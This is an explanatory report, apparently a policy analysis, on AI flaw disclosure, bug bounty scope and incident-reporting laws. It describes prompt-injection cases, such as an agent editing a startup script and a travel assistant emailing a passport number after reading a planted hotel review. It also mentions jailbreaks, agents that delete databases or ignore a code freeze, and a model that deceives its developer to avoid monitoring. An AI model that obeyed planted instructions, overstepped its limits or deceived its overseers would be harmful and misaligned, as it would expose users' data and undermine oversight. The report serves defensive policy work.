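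These examples assume that the agent runs on a model whose developer is subject to the rules:

| Failure | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a small company's database, which the company restores | Not reportable | Probably not serious enough |
| An agent emails a customer list to the wrong person | Not reportable | Possibly, if it infringes fundamental-rights obligations |
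| An agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier | Not reportable | Depends on what counts as serious |
| An agent's mistake seriously injures one patient | Only if it counts as loss of control | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but causes no harm | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably a near miss |

Neither state law defines "loss of control", so it isn't clear whether one bad decision by an otherwise obedient agent would count. The deception clause is the only part of the state definition that doesn't require someone to have suffered harm. Under the EU code, companies should include in their reports any pattern of near misses that may be connected to a serious incident, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report.

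California and New York must give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The state offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but the public will get anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* questions what consequences California's reports will have.

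Companies that sign the EU code take on more duties before an incident reaches a regulator. They agree to tell users how to report serious incidents, and to look for such incidents in the press, incident databases and social media. A company that followed the code would have a good chance of noticing a post like Lemkin's if its model were involved, but it would only have to report the deletion if the harm were serious.

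## Who carries the risk that the programs leave out?

When a vendor closes a report as out of scope, the flaw usually stays in the product, and the user, a company that built an app on the model, or a customer's security team may have to deal with it. Anthropic assigns one such risk to users in writing, but most vendors don't say who should bear the risks they exclude. In the EU, manufacturers now have to report some exploited flaws regardless of their bounty rules.

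### Users who approve everything

Claude Code has a mode that accepts edits automatically, which lets the agent change any file in its working folder. Other software on the computer may then run those files. For example, the agent might obey a planted instruction and edit a script that the programmer's editor runs at startup. The attacker's code would then run without anyone approving a command. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability and calls it "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode".

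The clause covers only edited files that other software runs. Anthropic's $100 reward for reports that lead to a documentation change has a broader effect. If Anthropic responds to a report only by documenting the danger, users have to read the documentation and protect themselves.

There is a reasonable case for both rules. Anthropic can't know which programs on someone's computer will run which files, while the user can find out, or leave the mode off. Agents are also useful in large part because they act autonomously. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who said that approving each request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

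This argument depends on users knowing what they have agreed to, and many don't look closely. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when reviewing an agent's requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

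People may also be less careful than they think. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

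Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline during a session is what one would expect if people were approving by habit.

Even a careful user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear how the command would affect their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

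People may turn on an automatic mode mainly to escape permission prompts, though doing so is a more deliberate decision than clicking "yes" for the fiftieth time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts: a sandbox, which is safe but takes a lot of configuring, and a setting that skips all permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

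People also don't necessarily choose better when they set rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action did.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, which is different from the one in the bounty clause, a classifier now makes the decision by checking each action and blocking those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

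If auto mode's classifier misses an action it should have blocked, Anthropic will find it harder to blame the user, who may never have turned auto mode on. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may review these changes better than routine prompts, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

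It seems fair to hold users responsible for choices they can understand, such as which folder an agent may edit and which passwords it may use. The vendor should be responsible for the defaults and for what a prompt shows, because it decides both.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

If flaws belong to the application, as NVIDIA argues, companies that build on models have to limit the harm a model can do, often without being able to inspect or retrain it. They can still do a lot, as Amazon did with its Strands tools, but they have fewer options if a product needs broad access and little supervision. A planted instruction that failed in a company's tests may also start to work after the model's maker updates the model.

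Each party controls a different part of the product:

| Party | Can change | Usually can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training and the filters on its own service | Which tools and data another company's app connects to the model |
| App maker | The app's tools, permissions and confirmation dialogs | How the model was trained |
| User | The mode, the folder and the credentials the agent gets | The model or the app's code |

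This division makes it hard for a finder to know where to send a report. Suppose a travel company's assistant, which runs on another company's model, reads a hotel review containing a planted instruction and emails a customer's passport number to the reviewer. The travel company could say that its code worked correctly and that the model should have ignored the instruction. The model maker could say that the app should have asked for confirmation before sending anything.

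Both replies could be consistent with the companies' rules. OpenAI's safety bounty covers only OpenAI's own products, and Anthropic's bounty excludes model responses. The finder could therefore get two refusals while the assistant kept leaking passport numbers.

Piao and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, without giving an actual case. They point out that a finder may not even know which model an app uses. They recommend that app makers do one of two things:

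- run a disclosure program and forward relevant reports to the model maker; or
- state which AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those companies' policies.

Forwarding is the better option for a case like the passport theft. The travel company can add a confirmation dialog whatever the model maker decides, and as a business customer it may get an answer more easily than a stranger would. Naming the model takes less work, but it only helps if the model maker accepts the report. Neither option settles who has to fix the flaw, so the two companies could still disagree after both have the report.

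Anthropic has some rules for flaws that involve other companies. It may share the details of a report with third parties, and it promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services. But it asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability they find until Anthropic has given written confirmation. A researcher who thinks a flaw belongs partly to Anthropic and partly to an app maker can't easily tell which rule applies.

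Anthropic pays $100 for flaws that other companies fix, which doesn't encourage finders to trace a flaw through two companies' products either. That work could take days, and the finder would probably earn more by looking for a flaw that clearly belongs to one company.

### Customers on older versions

A vendor that fixes a flaw without a CVE ID or an advisory protects the people who install the new version, but others may never learn that they need it. This is how it can happen with a tool that customers install themselves:

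1. The vendor releases a version that contains the fix but doesn't announce that the old version was vulnerable.
2. A customer has pinned the old version, meaning that its systems keep using that version until someone changes the setting. Companies do this so that an update can't unexpectedly break their work.
3. The customer's vulnerability scanner compares its installed software with lists of known flaws, which typically identify each flaw by its CVE ID. The scanner finds no match and raises no alert.
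4. The customer's patching rules set a deadline according to a flaw's severity. Without a recorded flaw, there is no severity rating and no deadline.
5. The update looks optional, so the staff put it off. Meanwhile, an attacker who compares the two versions may be able to work out what the vendor fixed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* raises this concern about the credential thefts that Aonan Guan demonstrated in coding agents on GitHub. Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, and his full account appeared in April 2026. In between, customers who relied on Anthropic to warn them had at most a revised section of its documentation. To find every affected project, a security team would have had to notice the revision and then search for the tool by hand.

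An advisory without a CVE ID would have helped customers who follow a vendor's announcements. But a large company may use thousands of software components, and its staff can't read the documentation for all of them every month. A CVE ID with accurate version numbers also reaches customers who miss the announcements, because their scanners can flag the affected software.

A vendor can repair a hosted service for everyone at once, so customers have no old version to replace. They may still need to know that the flaw existed, because the repair doesn't deal with anything that leaked earlier. If an assistant could have leaked a company's mail for three months, the company may want to search its logs, replace any passwords in that mail and warn its own customers.

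Many agents, such as Claude Code, run on the user's computer but use a model that runs on a server. Anthropic also runs a server-side check for planted instructions in incoming text, which it could presumably improve quickly for everyone. A fix to the permission dialog protects only the users who install it. An advisory should therefore specify which part the vendor changed, so that customers know whether they need to do anything.

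### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. Most of the rules apply from December 11, 2027, but one reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. If a manufacturer learns that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product, it has to notify a national computer security incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send:

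- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team may do so instead. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market. Unlike the incident-reporting laws in California and New York, the duty has no minimum amount of damage, so the theft of a single mailbox could trigger it.

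The definition of a vulnerability, any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, is broad enough to include prompt injection. A model's tendency to obey planted instructions is a susceptibility in the ordinary sense of the word, and the definition applies whether the cause lies in code or in a model. If a thief used a planted email to steal the contents of someone's mailbox through a covered assistant, the manufacturer would probably have to report the vulnerability, even if its bounty program would classify it as a model response.

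The definition doesn't name prompt injection. The closest support for including it is in the Act's preamble, in a passage on AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Under that passage, makers of these systems should consider attempts by unauthorized outsiders to change a system's "use, behaviour or performance", including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A planted instruction fits that description well, but the passage is about how makers assess risk, not what they must report.

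Several kinds of AI failure probably fall outside the duty:

- **Researchers' demonstrations.** The duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw, and the preamble exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. Guan's attacks alone wouldn't have triggered a report.
- **Most jailbreaks.** The preamble describes an exploited vulnerability as one that led to a security breach affecting users or other people. A chatbot that gives its own user a weapon recipe hasn't obviously caused a security breach.
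- **Accidents.** An agent that deletes a database by mistake has no malicious actor behind it. A separate duty to report severe incidents doesn't expressly require one, but the preamble links such incidents to the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance processes.

Hosted AI may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A coding agent that people install, and that depends on its maker's servers, seems to qualify. A chatbot that people use only through a website may not, because the preamble leaves many cloud services to a different EU law. The Act could cover the travel company's app but not the model behind it, which runs on another company's servers.

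### What the official guidance adds

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it. The guidance explains when remote processing is covered and when a manufacturer counts as "aware" of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A manufacturer is aware only after an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty.

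That test gives manufacturers some room when an attack works only occasionally. If a customer reports a stolen mailbox and the manufacturer's staff can't reproduce the theft, the manufacturer could say that it isn't yet reasonably certain. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the manufacturer would need its own records to show that it reported in time.

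The guidance also covers how soon manufacturers must fix flaws they know about. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that they may weigh the danger of a flaw against a genuine reason for a short delay, such as fixing other flaws in the same, slightly later release. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's own tolerance for risk aren't sufficient reasons by themselves to leave a known vulnerability unfixed. A vendor would therefore need a better reason than popularity with customers to keep a risky feature, at least once the flaw counts as a vulnerability under the Act.

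The rules that begin in December 2027 could fill several gaps in vendors' programs. Manufacturers will need a disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. This should help with the many AI vendors that now have no reporting channel. After manufacturers release a security update, they will also have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and the remedy. In justified cases, they may delay publication to give users time to install the update. The requirement doesn't mention CVE IDs, so scanners might still miss some flaws, but customers would at least have an advisory.

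App makers will have to report a vulnerability in a component to the component's maker and also address it in their own product, so they couldn't meet this duty just by referring the finder elsewhere. This is close to what Piao and colleagues recommend. It is less clear whether the duty extends to models. The Act defines software as computer code, and a model's weights may not count as code. A model that an app reaches over the internet may not count as part of the app.

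The Act also gives some support to Anthropic's use of documentation. If a security requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the preamble allows the manufacturer to address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. Anthropic could argue that its warning about the code reviewer that Guan attacked is one of these means. Regulators could answer that manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes running a security reviewer on untrusted code.

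### Liability when a report is out of scope

A bounty's scope doesn't determine whether the company is legally responsible when a flaw harms someone. The scope is part of an offer to researchers, and a customer who loses data usually hasn't seen it or agreed to it. The customer's separate contract with the vendor may limit what they can claim.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this distinction more important. According to Freshfields, the directive bases liability on the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer can remain responsible for as long as it can update the product. If a defect results from the lack of a security update that the manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer generally can't argue that the product was safe when it was first sold.

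Freshfields' analysis is relevant to reports that vendors close, though it doesn't discuss bounty programs. Suppose a finder shows a vendor how to stop an agent from leaking files, and the vendor rejects the report as intended behavior. If an attacker later uses the flaw, the injured person could use the report as evidence that the vendor knew about the danger and could have supplied a fix. They would still have to show that the product was defective and that the law covers their kind of loss.

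The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules. It may be hard to decide which rules apply to an agent that launched before that date and has received weekly updates since.

ENISA advises manufacturers to record their decision about each vulnerability, whether they fix the flaw or accept the risk, with the reasons, a responsible person and a review date. "Out of scope" would be a poor entry in an AI vendor's record because it explains why the vendor didn't pay the finder, but not why it thought leaving the flaw in place was safe.

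## Would AI flaws be better handled by a separate reporting system?

A separate reporting system would probably be better only in some respects. AI flaws need reviewers, legal protection and severity scales that ordinary security programs lack, but finders shouldn't have to work out which of two systems a report belongs in. Researchers have proposed a broader definition of a reportable flaw and a single form that can send a report to every affected company, and a demonstration version of that form appeared in July 2026. Neither will help much unless vendors have enough people to read the reports, and AI-generated reports are already straining many security teams.

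### Flaws judged by what the vendor promised

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that a report should be valid if it shows that a system doesn't behave as its vendor described, whether or not security is affected. The paper defines a flaw as any unexpected model behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. In an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users, the vendor would state what the system is for, how well it should perform and which problems it doesn't plan to fix.

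This definition covers bias, hallucinations and accidents, because it doesn't require an attacker. An agent that deletes a live database during a code freeze has a flaw if its maker said it would respect the freeze. A false email summary counts as a flaw if the vendor described the summaries as accurate, whether or not someone planted an instruction in the email.

One error usually isn't enough to justify a report, since everyone expects a model to make some. A vendor learns little from a single spam message that gets past a filter, but a reliable way to get any message past it is worth reporting. The evidence also has to be a fair sample. Suppose a malware detector's model card lists a 10% miss rate for malicious files. A finder who submits 25 missed files hasn't shown that the card is wrong, because they may have tried 250. They would have a good case if they had tested 100 malicious files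 chosen at random and the detector had missed 25.

The vendor would first check that the data support the report, then compare the behavior with the model card. If it rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could also examine confidential data that the vendor didn't want to show the finder. The vendor would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions, since retraining can bring an old flaw back.

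A vendor could still avoid reportable flaws by promising very little in its model card. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for one of Mistral's base models is too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, which would make flaws in a use reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the card doesn't mention it. But vendors would identify the common uses themselves at first, so a reluctant vendor could keep the list short.

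### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a trial of this approach at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the organizers deliberately wrote a model card that claimed too much. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

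The reviewers compared each report to a scientific argument that needed its own small peer review. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually for showing one failure of a known kind instead of a systematic problem. To keep people interested, the reviewers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the reviewers had stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts.

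The higher standard did improve some reports. A security engineer who had started with single jailbreaks learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid. But he needed several conversations with the reviewers to learn this. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without such in-person help, which a company with thousands of remote finders couldn't easily provide.

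Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The reviewers changed the model card to say that people shouldn't use OLMo for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat incidents in which lawyers cited court cases invented by a chatbot. That seems optimistic, since a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists probably won't read a model card either. Defining flaws by what the vendor promises also lets the vendor resolve a flaw by withdrawing the promise, without changing the model.

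The trial provides weaker evidence about the independent panel because the Allen Institute and its safety partner supplied the people who made the decisions, although volunteers helped participants argue their side.

### One form for many companies

A flaw in one model often affects others, and a finder who wants to warn all their makers has to report it to each one separately. Filling out forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The forms also differ greatly. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's bounty form and 53 on the one for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 systems they compared accept anonymous reports.

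*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and others, proposed a standard report, broad legal protection for researchers, and a center that would send each report to everyone affected. Bugcrowd, which hosts bug bounties, welcomed the center as an extension of how software vendors already coordinate on shared flaws. In an example of this routing from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models, while a government agency might subscribe to everything about cybersecurity.

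FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, puts much of this into practice. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them with two questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, and whether someone could use it with bad intent. The answers lead to four kinds of report, into which the cases in earlier sections would probably fall like this:

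| | No harm yet | Harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could misuse it** | Vulnerability: a finder's test of a planted email, or a new universal jailbreak | Security incident: a thief's use of the planted email |
| **No likely misuse** | Hazard: an agent that sometimes ignores a code freeze | Real-world incident: a database that such an agent deleted |

(A third question asks about child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.)

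FLARE-AI uses "vulnerability" more loosely than the CVE Program does. Its form makes it easier to reach the right company, but its labels don't determine what that company accepts. Anthropic's bounty, for example, would still exclude a jailbreak labeled as a vulnerability.

A separate reporting system would help more with the travel assistant that leaks passport numbers. A finder could send the same report to the travel company, the model maker and the CERT Coordination Center, so neither company could assume the other alone was handling it. The center's experts would review the report and could arrange disclosure with everyone affected. They could also issue a CVE ID, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

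When FLARE-AI launched in July, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations. The others were still working on the connection, but finders could download a finished report and send it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but that does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organization with more authority, at least for jailbreaks. Their proposed clearinghouse would grade each report against a shared standard, notify all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the flaw before the finder could publish. The companies would fund the rewards. Finders complain most about vendors' control over severity and publication. The clearinghouse would remove that control, which gives vendors little incentive to join. It would also hold a collection of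 working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by not storing reports unless the finder chooses to send them.

Companies have made some progress on sharing information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged a sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to disclose how much they use the agreement.

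A newer proposal, SAFE, covers accidents as well as attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SAFE would let organizations confidentially share security incidents, agent misbehavior and near misses. The alliance behind it would analyze the reports, warn those affected and look for recurring failures. It had more than 120 members, including Visa and Intel, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined. Without them, the alliance could warn companies that use agents but would have less influence over the models those agents run on.

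### Permission to test a model

Someone who looks for security flaws in good faith has more legal protection than someone who tests what a model will say. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Many vendors also promise not to sue security researchers who follow their rules. But checking a chatbot for racial bias, or asking it for bomb-making instructions to see whether it refuses, may not count as security research under these policies.

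Researchers may also be breaking the vendor's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to obtain harmful output. Broadly worded terms can prohibit automated data collection too, which a researcher may need to run the same prompt a thousand times. Researchers risk losing their accounts as well as being sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the accounts of people who expose flaws. A researcher who loses their account can't finish the study or check whether a repair worked.

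A program's scope can therefore affect who is protected as well as who is paid. If safe harbor covers only research within the program's scope, a vendor that excludes jailbreaks may leave the people who test for them unprotected. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models (large models that other products build on) offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

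In January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer testers legal protection. It extends HackerOne's existing safe harbor for security research to cover research on AI safety and unintended behavior. It isn't clear which AI vendors have adopted it, so testers still need to check each program's rules before they start.

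Even a generous safe harbor promise binds only the company that makes it. If a model's maker authorized a test of the travel assistant, the travel company could still object to someone probing its app. Safe harbor also doesn't help a finder who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and wants to warn a second vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add exceptions to these agreements for disclosure to governments and other affected companies. That seems a reasonable minimum, because a company can keep a dangerous prompt secret from the public without keeping it from a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same attack.

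### Identifiers and scores for AI

Some proposals would add AI expertise to the existing security system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has drafted a manual for a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that would cover flaws in agents. This authority couldn't simply overrule vendors, which usually have the right of first refusal. It could be useful when a vendor declines or isn't a CNA, since the authority's staff would know how to test an attack that works only sometimes.

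OWASP, the security nonprofit, has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adjusts it for what the agent can do. It rates ten "risk amplification factors", including whether the agent's permissions can change, whether it can delegate work to other agents and whether it can alter its own code.

Spektion, a security company, gives the example of a medium-severity flaw, with a CVSS score of 6.0, in an agent that scores 7 out of 10 on these factors. AIVSS uses the 7 to raise the score, and also accounts for the threat and any mitigations. If the same flaw were in a chatbot that could only answer questions, the factor total would be lower and the increase smaller. Both would score 6.0 under CVSS alone, so a security team with time to fix only one wouldn't know to choose the agent.

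The extra number can look more precise than it is. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal scales, whose numbers show only rank. An agent that scores 8 has more of the listed abilities than one that scores 4, but isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. A security team might learn as much from a list of what the agent can do.

AIVSS is also of little use for rating jailbreaks, because it starts from a CVSS score. CVSS gives 0 to anything that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a prompt that reliably produced instructions for a nerve agent could score 0 out of 10. Anthropic designed its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks to fill this gap by rating what the attacker gains. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's sample ratings range from CJS-0, the lowest, for a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in tutorials, to CJS-4, the highest, for a publicly shared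 prompt that turns off safety behavior across many kinds of attack.

A scale like this could make disputes between companies and governments easier to settle. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, there was no agreed way to rate how serious the reported jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The companies would still grade jailbreaks of their own models, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals.

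### Who would read the reports?

The main argument against accepting more kinds of report is that vendors can't keep up with the ones they already get. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. They described duplicates, invented evidence, exaggerated severity and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Obvious junk is becoming rarer, but a polished report takes longer to reject. In its summary of the responses, the CVE Program named triage as the main bottleneck and said burnout was widespread.

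Companies have begun to limit the reports they accept. Apple has capped the number of open reports, and Google has frozen part of its open source bounty.

Reports about model behavior could make this much worse. Finding a plausible flaw in GitHub's servers takes some skill, even with AI, but anyone can get a chatbot to say something wrong. The DEF CON reviewers had to change their rules within a day, with 495 people in one room and $50 at stake. They also consulted experts on the legal system, and used available tools and what they had studied outside computing to judge such things as whether a chemical formula was dangerous. A vendor whose model answers questions on every subject would need far more kinds of expert.

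A shared form could add to triagers' workload as well. If a triager needs half an hour to reject a bad report, sending it to 12 companies wastes six hours of work. A clearinghouse that checked each report once before passing it on would avoid most of that waste. McGregor and colleagues also recommend a reputation system, so reviewers can prioritize reports from people with a good record. Such a system is hard to combine with anonymous reporting, which FLARE-AI allows to protect finders who fear retaliation.

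AI flaws can be easier to check than many ordinary bugs because software can often repeat the test. If a report consists of a prompt and a bad answer, the vendor can run the prompt a hundred times before anyone reads the report. Cattell and colleagues include this kind of automated testing in their proposal. It would filter out fabricated results and show how often an attack works, which would also settle arguments about whether the attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold.

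But a vendor can't tell whether an answer is harmful just by repeating the prompt. At DEF CON, automatic scoring without human labels proved "more confusing than useful". Speakers at the CVE forum warned that AI triage tools can misclassify reports or be manipulated. Reports about prompt injection are a particular problem because they contain prompt injections, and a model that reads one may follow its instructions.

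Turning reports away saves the vendor's time but leaves the flaws in place. Most of the forum's complaints were about reports on ordinary software, and those would keep coming even if every vendor refused to discuss model behavior. A vendor could reasonably keep isolated bad answers in its feedback tool, where it can count them, and accept a fuller report only if the finder explains a repeatable method or shows serious harm. The vendor would then still accept reports of a universal jailbreak or an agent that ignores a code freeze, but exclude most of the $50 prompts.

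### One channel or two?

A separate channel could make it easier to send these reports to people qualified to assess them, since a security engineer may know nothing about biological viruses and a biologist may know nothing about network sandboxes. The two kinds of report may also need different evidence and different rewards. But reports sent to a separate channel might be ignored, as when Barton-Cooper sent a chemical weapon jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

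OpenAI avoids part of the problem by moving reports between its safety and security bounties. If a finder chooses the wrong program, staff can transfer the report instead of closing it. Anthropic closed Johann Rehberger's report of data theft after wrongly treating it as a safety issue, and he had to challenge the decision himself. A transfer would have avoided the five-day dispute that followed.

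But the two programs have different rules, so transferring a report could change its reward or whether it qualifies. Neither public program accepts jailbreaks, so someone who finds one has to apply to a private program, which may cover a different subject.

A single place to submit reports, with specialist teams behind it, would work better than a separate system for AI flaws. The finder would get one tracking number, and the vendor would decide which team should handle the report. A report that a chatbot gave instructions for a biological weapon could go to a biologist, and one about a missing confirmation dialog could go to an engineer. The vendor could still set separate rewards for each type. If the teams disagreed about who was responsible, the report would stay open until they decided.

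Vendors should also apply the same deadlines to both kinds of report. Anthropic has a deadline for acknowledging vulnerability reports but none for jailbreak emails. A deadline for a decision by a person would be more useful, since acknowledgments can be automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks affect each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. A company could publish the same figures for its safety and security teams now, so that outsiders could see whether either team's queue had stalled.
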